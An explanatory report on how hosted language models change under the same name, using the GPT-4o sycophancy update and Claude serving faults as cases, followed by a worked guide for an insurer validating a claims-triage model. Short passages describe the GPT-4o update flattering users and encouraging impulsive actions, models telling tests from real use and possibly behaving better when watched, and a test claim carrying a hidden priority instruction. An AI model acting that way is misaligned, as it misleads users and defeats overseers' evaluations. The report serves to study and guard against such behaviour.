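The vendor of a hosted language model can change it overnight, and the deployer may find out only when the answers start to look different. By contrast, a hospital keeps its version of Epic's sepsis model until its own staff replace it, and the insurers who were surprised by RMS's version 11 in 2011 knew that they had a new version.

### How a model changes behind its name

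Deployers request a hosted model by name. A general name such as "gpt-4" refers to whichever version the vendor currently prefers. In June 2023, OpenAI moved that name from its March version to its June version. Software that used the name then received answers from different weights, although its owners had changed nothing. Vendors also offer fixed version names, usually containing a date, which should refer to the same weights for as long as the vendor supports them. Developers call using such a name "pinning".

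The answer also depends on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In a product like ChatGPT, the vendor writes this prompt and can change it at any time. Some deployers instead build their own software, which sends requests directly to the model through the vendor's application programming interface (API), and write most of the instructions themselves.

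The provider runs the model on many computers, and a fault there can make the output worse even if the weights haven't changed. Some providers also compress the weights to save money. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight is a 16-bit number, but 35 gigabytes if the provider rounds each one to 4 bits. The rounding changes some answers, occasionally for the worse.

One name can cover several models. When OpenAI put GPT-5 into ChatGPT in August 2025, it added a router that passed easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower, more careful one. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. At launch, OpenAI also removed the previous main model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after many of them complained.

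A fixed version name protects a deployer against only some of these changes:

| Change | Does a fixed version name prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, if the vendor honours the name |
| New system instructions | No, but a deployer that uses the API avoids most of them |
| Serving faults | No |
| Compression | Only if the vendor promises to leave that version alone |
| Routing between models | Yes, if the name refers to one model, though requests can still go astray by mistake |
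| Retirement | No, the name stops working |

Vendors sometimes change the model behind a dated name. In May 2025 Google redirected the name of its 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a 6 May version, and told developers that they did not need to do anything. Vendors promise less for a preview than for a finished release, but deployers that had relied on the date in the name still got new weights.

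### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, within a year, made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, ChatGPT's users therefore had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million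 people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them will have used it on those days.

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write several answers to a question, scores them with a set of reward signals, and trains the model to give the high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

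A small change in how training weights its reward signals can push a model towards flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.2. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

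The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour before release, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

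Users noticed the problem at once. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints, some of them about the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail. A company whose staff used ChatGPT to criticise draft decisions would therefore have had no warning that the criticism might become milder, while one that used a dated version of GPT-4o through the API would have continued to use the old weights.

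OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. The promise to announce updates is more useful to deployers, since they can test a new version only if they know it exists.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had the opposite problem with its Claude models a few months later. The weights stayed the same, but three faults in the systems that run them made the answers worse, as Anthropic explains in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

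The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could accept much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

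The other two faults began on 25 August. One was a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, which occasionally gave high probabilities to words that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got obvious errors in computer code. This fault affected the Opus 4 and 4.1 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other fault affected the choice of the next word. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks from the most probable ones. New code for this step exposed a hidden error in another program, which sometimes returned the wrong list of candidates. Anthropic confirmed this fault in its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected it in two others.

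The same model could be more reliable from one provider than from another. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their clouds. At its worst, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The two faults of 25 August affected neither service.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. InfoQ (2025) reported that users began complaining in August and early September, and that the problem at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, shows that the company added a model to the list of those affected as late as 12 September. Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after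 the first fault began.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question could still be right. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The faults caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

The first fault was also hard to catch because it was rare. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, only about four questions in a 500-question test will be affected. The routing also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so one customer could get poor responses repeatedly while another, running the same test at the same time, saw nothing wrong.

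Pinning a model version would not have helped, because customers who had pinned Sonnet 4 were getting the weights they had asked for. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. Customers cannot check this, although the company's explanation of these three faults is detailed enough to be credible. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

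### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Six months later, Claude Code's users were again complaining that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the tool seem frozen. In the company's tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much faster answers. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message, but most users kept the new default, and many then found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

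On 26 March, Anthropic changed its software to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but an error made it delete reasoning at every later step too. Claude therefore worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic corrected the error on 10 April.

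The last change added two sentences to the system prompt, instructing the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of tests and introduced the limits on 16 April. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limits on 20 April.

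A drop of three percentage points in a model's success rate is easy to miss. If a change lowers the rate from 80% to 77%, the model will solve about 385 of 500 tasks instead of 400. But two runs of an unchanged model, each on a fresh set of 500 tasks, could easily differ by 13 through luck alone. To detect such a drop reliably, a vendor needs thousands of tasks of the kind that the change affects.

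Anthropic's staff also used different versions of the tool than customers did, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion error from them. The error passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic later tested two of its own models on the faulty code, and only the newer one found the error. The company said users had made the corrections possible by sending specific, reproducible examples.

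The API was not affected, so a company that had built its own programming tool on the same models would have seen no decline. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The weights had stayed the same, but on 4 March Anthropic deliberately gave up some quality for speed. It made little difference to a user of Claude Code which part of the system had changed.

### Measuring change from outside

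Researchers have tried to detect such changes without the vendor's help since at least 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy appeared to fall from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that couldn't tell whether a number was prime would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that the March version had nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". In their view, a change in behaviour had been mistaken for a loss of ability.

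Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, not 84%, so the two groups disagree about the March version, but both results suggest that the June version did little better than chance. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That is also a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have recovered the lost accuracy.

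A change in a model's behaviour can cause problems for deployers even if the model remains as capable as before. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A programmer could have deleted the marks, but software that ran each answer automatically would have failed nine times in ten.

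In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether companies that offer someone else's downloadable model actually serve that model. They collected answers from each company's service and from the original weights, then measured whether answers from the two sources were as similar to each other as answers from the same source.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model chooses A 90% of the time while the service chooses A 70% of the time. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.58, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.66. The measure adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.08. If the service used the original model, the result would be zero apart from random error.

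With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught altered models about 77% of the time. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag only one or two of 31 services running the original weights. Compression and faulty settings would also produce such a difference, so it does not prove that the 11 services were worse or that anyone meant to deceive.

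The test is much weaker when a provider substitutes another model only some of the time. If the service in the example used the substitute for a fifth of its requests, it would choose A 86% of the time, and the measure would fall 25-fold, from 0.08 to 0.0032. Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-only tests had difficulty detecting occasional substitution and light compression.

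Some services also return the model's probabilities for each word, which reveal far more than the words alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested a single word and tracked its average probability. This could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many vendors do not provide these probabilities, and the method does not show whether a change is harmful.

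Tests of skill can show whether a difference matters. In August 2025 the company Artificial Analysis gave the same mathematics test to several services that ran gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The best services scored 93.3% and the worst 36.7%. Microsoft's service scored 80% because it ran older software that ignored the requested amount of reasoning. A customer comparing only names and prices would not have seen these differences.

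When a model's weights are secret, outsiders cannot compare it with the original, so they depend on their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, from before and during the decline of spring 2026. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but her findings closely match the symptoms. Logs like these cannot rule out that the users' tasks had also changed. A deployer can separate the two causes by giving the model the same set of questions at regular intervals.

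### Notice periods and retirement

Even a vendor that never alters a fixed version will eventually withdraw it. The terms that the main vendors published in 2025 differed considerably:

| Service | Notice before retirement | Expected life of a finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Usually at least a year |
| OpenAI | Set model by model; three months for the GPT-4.5 preview | Set model by model |
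| Google Vertex AI | Retirement date listed in advance | About a year |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | At least 60 days | At least 12 months, plus 6 for existing customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | At least 6 months | At least 12 months |

Preview versions have weaker protection. Microsoft, for example, promised only 30 days' notice for them. The terms can also depend on the seller. Amazon promised its Claude customers a longer notice period than Anthropic promised its own.

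Sixty days is short for any use that needs careful validation. Mass General Brigham's silent test of Epic's revised sepsis model took more than five months. A hospital that took as long to test a new language model would lose the old one three months before it finished. It would then have to switch before testing was complete or stop using AI for that task. The best option is to begin testing each new version as soon as it comes out, but if a version is available for a year and takes five months to test, the hospital can use it for only seven months.

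In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This would make it possible to investigate an old failure, but it does not give customers a right to keep using a retired model. Many insurers, by contrast, could keep running an older hurricane model while they studied the new one.

### Vendor control and frozen weights

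The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has treated a vendor's continuing control over its model as a danger in itself. In March 2026 it excluded Claude from its supply chain because Anthropic would not drop contract terms against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The Department had also cited Anthropic's power to alter safeguards and weights, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the court pointed out that the company shapes each new version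 through training and that the Department could not use systems "trapped in amber". The majority did not require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought that the law covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In August a California court had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under another law, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it.

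A deployer can remove most of the vendor's control over a model by downloading its weights and running them itself. The vendor then cannot change, restrict or retire that copy. A bank that has to explain in 2028 why it rejected a loan application in 2026 can run the same application through the same weights. To reproduce the answer, it also needs the original prompt, the settings and the version of the software that ran the model, because updating that software can change the output even if the weights stay the same.

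The deployer also takes over the vendor's work of running the model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights, and it needs memory for the text it is processing. If the deployer compresses the weights to use fewer chips, it has to test how the compression affects the model's output. Its engineers have to find the kind of serving fault that Anthropic's specialists missed for weeks, with far fewer users to report it. They also have to protect the system from attackers, and add filters against misuse if the vendor's hosted version relied on them.

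A frozen model also keeps its faults. It has no information about laws or products that appeared after its training, and it will not receive the vendor's correction when someone discovers a new way to manipulate its output. The deployer must still replace it eventually, but can choose the date and run the old and new versions side by side for as long as needed. A small firm without engineers could pay a cloud company to run the downloaded weights, but would then have to check that the company was using them. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test, 11 of the 31 services apparently were not running the original weights.

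## How a deployer could validate a hosted language model

A deployer can test a hosted model on its own cases before relying on it, and again whenever something changes, even though it cannot look inside the model. Many insurers are only now reaching the stage of testing before reliance. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of responding insurers were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The risk these insurers mentioned most often was inaccurate output.

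Suppose an insurer receives 50,000 home and motor claims a year and wants a hosted language model to sort them as they arrive. The figures in this example are invented. The model reads the claimant's message, attachments and policy, then puts the claim in one of three queues. Urgent claims, such as one from a family with no heating in January, make up about 5% of the total and get a phone call the same day. Another 15% go to specialists in injuries, lawsuits and fraud. The remaining 80% are routine and can wait a week.

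The insurer can follow the three steps that Lloyd's set out for hurricane models: understand the model, relate it to its own business, and recommend how to use it.

### Understanding the model

The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative AI, but it gives a useful list of what to learn about a vendor's model: its design, the data behind it and its performance. The insurer should write down whatever the vendor's documents leave out. *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (Informa Connect, 2026), a trade article about banks, advises treating whatever the user cannot inspect as a risk that the company explicitly accepts.

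The insurer can find out which version of the model it is using, when the vendor will retire that version, which languages the vendor has tested, and whether the vendor may train on the claims it receives. The insurer should also check what its own software does with very long files. If the software cuts them short to save money, an injury mentioned on the last page may never reach the model.

### Choosing the claims and the pass mark

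The insurer wastes a phone call if the model marks a routine claim as urgent, but a family may spend a week in the cold if it marks an urgent claim as routine. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical questions and measures missed urgent cases separately from overall accuracy. The insurer therefore defines a harmful error as an urgent claim that the model puts in either of the other queues.

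The insurer also sets the pass mark before it sees any results, so that nobody can move it afterwards. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's digital regulator, advises this and suggests human performance as one possible standard. The insurer's staff miss about 2% of urgent claims, so the model passes only if the test can rule out a miss rate above 2%. For a few errors the limit is zero. If the model puts a message about a gas leak in the routine queue even once, the insurer has to fix the problem and test again.

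The insurer then draws 1,000 claims at random from the past year. About 50 of them will be urgent, so it adds 250 urgent claims from older files to make about 300. It also picks 150 difficult claims, with bad spelling, handwritten letters, contradictory dates or several languages. In a few of these, an attachment contains a hidden instruction telling the model to give the claim top priority. The insurer uses the random claims to measure overall accuracy, the urgent ones to measure the miss rate and the difficult ones to find weak points. It should report the three results separately, because an average of all 1,400 would not reflect its usual mix of claims.

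The deployer should look for urgent claims by searching the old urgent queue and by checking what happened to claims later. Without the later check, the test will leave out urgent claims that staff missed, and the model may miss the same ones.

Each file also has to contain only what was in it on the day it arrived. In emergency medicine, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed fairly well with the correct urgency level when they read completed records. When the models followed a conversation between nurse and patient as it unfolded, the best scored 0.295 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on the same conversations. Claim files also grow over time, and the surveyor's report that makes a claim obviously urgent may arrive a week after the first message.

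### Labelling the answers

Two experienced handlers label each claim without seeing the model's answer or each other's. They need written definitions before they start. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that a claimant's description of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's view of the injury are different pieces of information, and that an insurer should decide which one it wants to record. Here the correct label is the queue a careful handler would choose using only the information available when the claim arrived.

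High agreement between the two handlers may be due to chance. If each marked 5% of the claims as urgent at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of all claims (0.95² + 0.05²). The insurer should check how often they agree on the claims that at least one of them marked urgent, and ask a senior colleague to settle the disagreements.

Using past decisions as labels would be much cheaper, but it would measure how well the model imitates past staff. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model on past warranty claims. It recommended almost exactly the recorded action in about 80% of the cases they evaluated. General commercial models did substantially worse, which shows the risk of using one without testing it. But if the original staff had often approved unnecessary repairs, the trained model would have scored well by doing the same.

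### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose the model puts all 300 urgent claims in the right queue. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The model passes, but at a 1% miss rate it would still miss 25 of the 2,500 urgent claims that arrive each year.

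The 300 cases have to be urgent claims. If the insurer had tested 300 random claims, only about 15 would have been urgent, and a model that misses 18% of urgent claims has a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. The insurer could then have truthfully reported "no harmful errors in 300 claims" for that model.

The claims must also be independent. Suppose the 300 claims came from 30 storms, with ten similar claims from each, and the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. The insurer then effectively has 30 cases, and the upper limit rises to nearly 10%.

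Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that the standard formula for a margin of error gives zero when a model makes no mistakes, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which common software includes. For no misses in 300, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%, which is slightly more cautious than the shortcut.

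IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. That is enough to find common faults with little effort. But a model that answers 50 prompts without error could plausibly still have a failure rate as high as 6%, and one that answers 200 without error could have a rate as high as 1.5%. A deployer with a strict limit on harmful errors therefore often needs more prompts.

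### Testing the whole system

The model is only one part of the system the insurer will use. Software retrieves the policy, a prompt defines what counts as urgent, and staff act on the result. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's account of a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, argues that connecting such parts creates more places for things to go wrong, while most testing still focuses on the model alone.

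A system can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If the software often retrieves last year's policy, most claims will still reach the right queue, because urgency seldom depends on the policy. The fault will show only when a customer has recently added emergency cover. So the insurer checks separately, on 100 claims, whether the software found the right document. *InsClaimBench* (2026) divides claims decisions in a similar way. Six models and a group of human evaluators first judge each rule that applies to a claim, then decide separately whether the insurer should pay. A deployer that tests this way can see whether a wrong decision came from misreading a rule or from combining the rules badly.

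How safe a model is in use depends partly on the staff who work with it. If the model misses 2% of urgent claims and handlers notice half of those the same day, the system as a whole misses 1%. After several quiet months, the handlers may start to skim and notice only one in ten. The system then misses 1.8%, although the model has not changed. The insurer can measure this by occasionally adding invented urgent claims to the routine queue and counting how many the handlers catch. It should tell the handlers in advance that it does this.

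### Wording, repeated runs and a second model

To find out how much the wording matters, the insurer takes 100 urgent claims and rewrites each one in three ways without changing the facts. One version has spelling mistakes, another is a long complaint with the urgent fact in its last line, and a third has a name more common in another ethnic group. Suppose the model catches all 100 originals but misses seven when the urgent fact comes last. The insurer can change the prompt to fix this, but it then has to test the new prompt on claims it did not use when making the change, because the new prompt may only work on those seven.

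A hosted model can also give different answers to the same file. If it sorts a certain claim correctly nine times out of ten, that claim will probably pass a single test, but one in ten customers with similar claims will still wait a week. The insurer should therefore run the test several times and report both the average and the worst run. Informa Connect's example of a useful result is an average score of 0.88 over twenty runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a pass mark of 0.85. Ten runs on 300 claims produce 3,000 answers, but the insurer still has only 300 different claims, so it cannot divide 3 by 3,000 to get an upper limit on the error rate. An insurer with a statistician could use the more elaborate statistical models of test-score uncertainty that NIST, the US standards agency, has tried on 22 language models.

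The Federal Reserve accepts comparison with other models as a practical check when a model's theory is hard to examine. If the insurer gives the same 1,000 claims to another vendor's model and the two models disagree on 70, its staff can read those 70 closely. Agreement is less informative, because two models can make the same mistake. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* found that the reliability of agreement between two models depended on the category, and it warns against accepting answers automatically just because two models agree.

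### Comparing two versions

Six months later the vendor releases a new version. The insurer runs it on the same 1,000 random claims and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 875 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 65 |

Accuracy has fallen from 92% to 89%. To judge whether this could be luck, the insurer can ignore the 940 claims on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, the other 60 should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split by squaring the difference and dividing by the total: (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15. By chance, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and one of 15 or more about once in 9,000. Some software, including *evalci* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 14.0 and the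 same conclusion.

Using the same claims for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the insurer had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 claims, the same fall would have given a figure of about 5, because one set might have been harder.

The insurer also needs to know how big the fall is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for comparisons like this one. Here it runs from 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points, or roughly 700 to 2,300 more wrongly sorted claims a year.

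Suppose instead that 30 claims are newly wrong and 30 newly right. Accuracy is 92% for both versions and McNemar's statistic is zero, so a manager who sees only the summary would approve the switch. But 60 outcomes in 1,000 have changed, or about 3,000 a year. Someone has to read the changed claims, because the 30 gains may be specialist claims that the old version treated as routine, while the 30 losses may include families without heating.

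The insurer therefore reruns the 300 urgent claims as well. Suppose the new version misses six that the old one caught. With so few changes, the insurer should use an exact calculation. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Six misses in 300 is 2%, the same as the staff's rate, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The insurer cannot rule out a rate above 2%, so the new version fails, even though its overall accuracy matches the old version's.

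An update can make a model fail cases it used to get right, even when its average accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates of small downloadable models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. None of the warning signs tested predicted these failures for every task and update, and the signs require access to model internals that closed hosted models do not give. Large hosted models may behave differently, but their deployers are even less able to predict which answers will change, so they have to rerun old cases to find out.

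Because old cases may not resemble current claims, the insurer can run both versions on live claims for four weeks before switching, while staff act only on the old version's answers. About 3,850 claims will arrive in that time, and if the versions disagree on 8% of them, staff will have to review about 310. This review will miss claims on which both versions give the same wrong answer. The whole exercise must fit within the vendor's notice period, which may be only 60 days. The insurer can run the same test before it first introduces the model, comparing the model's answers with staff decisions.

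### Limits on use, monitoring and a fallback

After the first test, the insurer might recommend using the model for typed claims in English and leaving handwritten letters and other languages to staff. The model would not be allowed to reject or pay claims, and someone would read every claim it marked as routine within one working day. Reading 40,000 routine claims at one minute each takes about 670 hours a year, while sorting all 50,000 claims by hand at four minutes each takes about 3,300. The insurer would keep most of the saving, and a family whose claim the model wrongly marked as routine would wait at most one working day if the reader notices the mistake.

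If the insurer is in a hurry, it could begin with a tenth of its claims. The Federal Reserve allows banks to use a model before they finish validating it when the need is urgent, provided they tell the people affected about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The insurer also decides in advance what will trigger a new test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, prompt, retrieval method or main documents change. Informa Connect adds changes in use to these triggers, such as when a system approved for drafting starts to influence decisions. The vendor may not announce a change, so the insurer should also run the same set of about 200 claims through the model every week.

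Spot checks find rare errors slowly. Suppose the insurer had used the rejected version, and it had missed 50 urgent claims a year and put nearly all of them among the 40,000 routine ones. If staff carefully checked 50 random routine claims a week, they would find about three of the 50 in a year. The insurer would learn of these errors sooner by counting the claims that handlers move out of the routine queue and by reading complaints.

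The insurer also needs a way to sort claims without the model. The model's old version is a good fallback while the vendor still offers it. After that, people have to sort the claims, which takes 64 hours in an ordinary week, nearly the work of two full-time staff. A storm that brings 5,000 claims in a week would raise that to more than 330 hours. The insurer should therefore train more than two people and occasionally practise switching to manual sorting. A simple list of words such as "gas" and "hospital" could help them find the most urgent claims first.

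### What testing from outside cannot show

Some failures are too rare for testing to find. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one claim in 10,000, the insurer would need to test about 30,000 suitable claims with no failures. It cannot label that many, so for very rare and very serious errors it has to rely on limiting how the model is used.

The results also apply only to the kinds of claim in the sample. If last year had no major flood, the test gives little evidence of how the model would perform in a week when a third of all claims are urgent and many claimants write from emergency shelters. The same is true for a new type of policy or a new kind of fraud.

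A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions in training. This is a serious problem for public tests, and NIST launched a programme that keeps its test data secret to address it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An insurer's private files are much safer to test with until the insurer sends them to a vendor that may train on them. The contract should forbid such training, and the insurer should never send the correct labels.

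Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each closed family did best. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would look safer than it is.

The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but a model that recognises a test may not act on it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one group of researchers found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested, and another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The insurer also has an advantage over most testers because its test claims are real.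 The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the tasks are the same in testing and in use, any suspicion they arouse should be about the same too, so the results remain a reasonable guide to how the model behaves in use. The insurer should send test claims through its ordinary software and remove signs of testing, such as file names containing "test".

### Stated reasoning and interpretability tools

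Many language models can explain their answers, which helps handlers check facts. If the model writes that nobody was hurt but the letter mentions a broken wrist, the handler can correct the error in seconds. But the model generates the explanation too, and may leave out what produced the answer. Li and colleagues note, for example, that a model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it.

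The insurer can partly test the model's explanations. Suppose the explanation for marking a claim as urgent is that the family has no heating. The insurer deletes the sentence about heating from the claim letter and runs the claim again. If the model still marks it as urgent, and nothing else in the letter is urgent, the stated reason was not the whole reason. If this happens in 30 of 100 claims, staff should not use the explanations to decide which answers to trust. If it happens in two, the explanations are more useful, though only for claims like those in the test.

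Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the numbers a model computes and try to find out what happens inside it. The Federal Reserve mentions interpretability measures as a possible substitute when examining a model's theory is impractical. The deployer of a hosted model usually cannot use these tools, because they require access to the model's internals. A deployer that runs downloaded weights can use them, but will have trouble interpreting the findings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably match a model's internal picture of its situation with its statements and subsequent actions. An insurer that has studied a model's explanations or internals therefore still needs to test the model on the insurer's own claims.

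### The labour, and what a small deployer can do

A rough estimate for the invented insurer's first validation looks like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Finding 1,400 claims and restoring each file to its first day | 90 |
| Labelling by two handlers, six minutes per claim each | 280 |
| Settling 140 disagreements, 15 minutes each | 35 |
| Writing test software and checking retrieved policies | 80 |
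| Rewording claims, repeating runs and trying a second model | 60 |
| Reviewing 310 differences from live claims, ten minutes each | 52 |
| Writing the report and having an independent colleague challenge it | 60 |
| Total | 657 |

This is about four months' work for one person. Nearly half of it is labelling, which the insurer does not have to repeat for the next version, so a later comparison might take 100 to 150 hours. The weekly check of 50 routine claims adds about 260 hours a year. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) observes that staff time and cost limit how many claims documents an insurer can review by hand, which is a reason to use the model but also makes testing it expensive.

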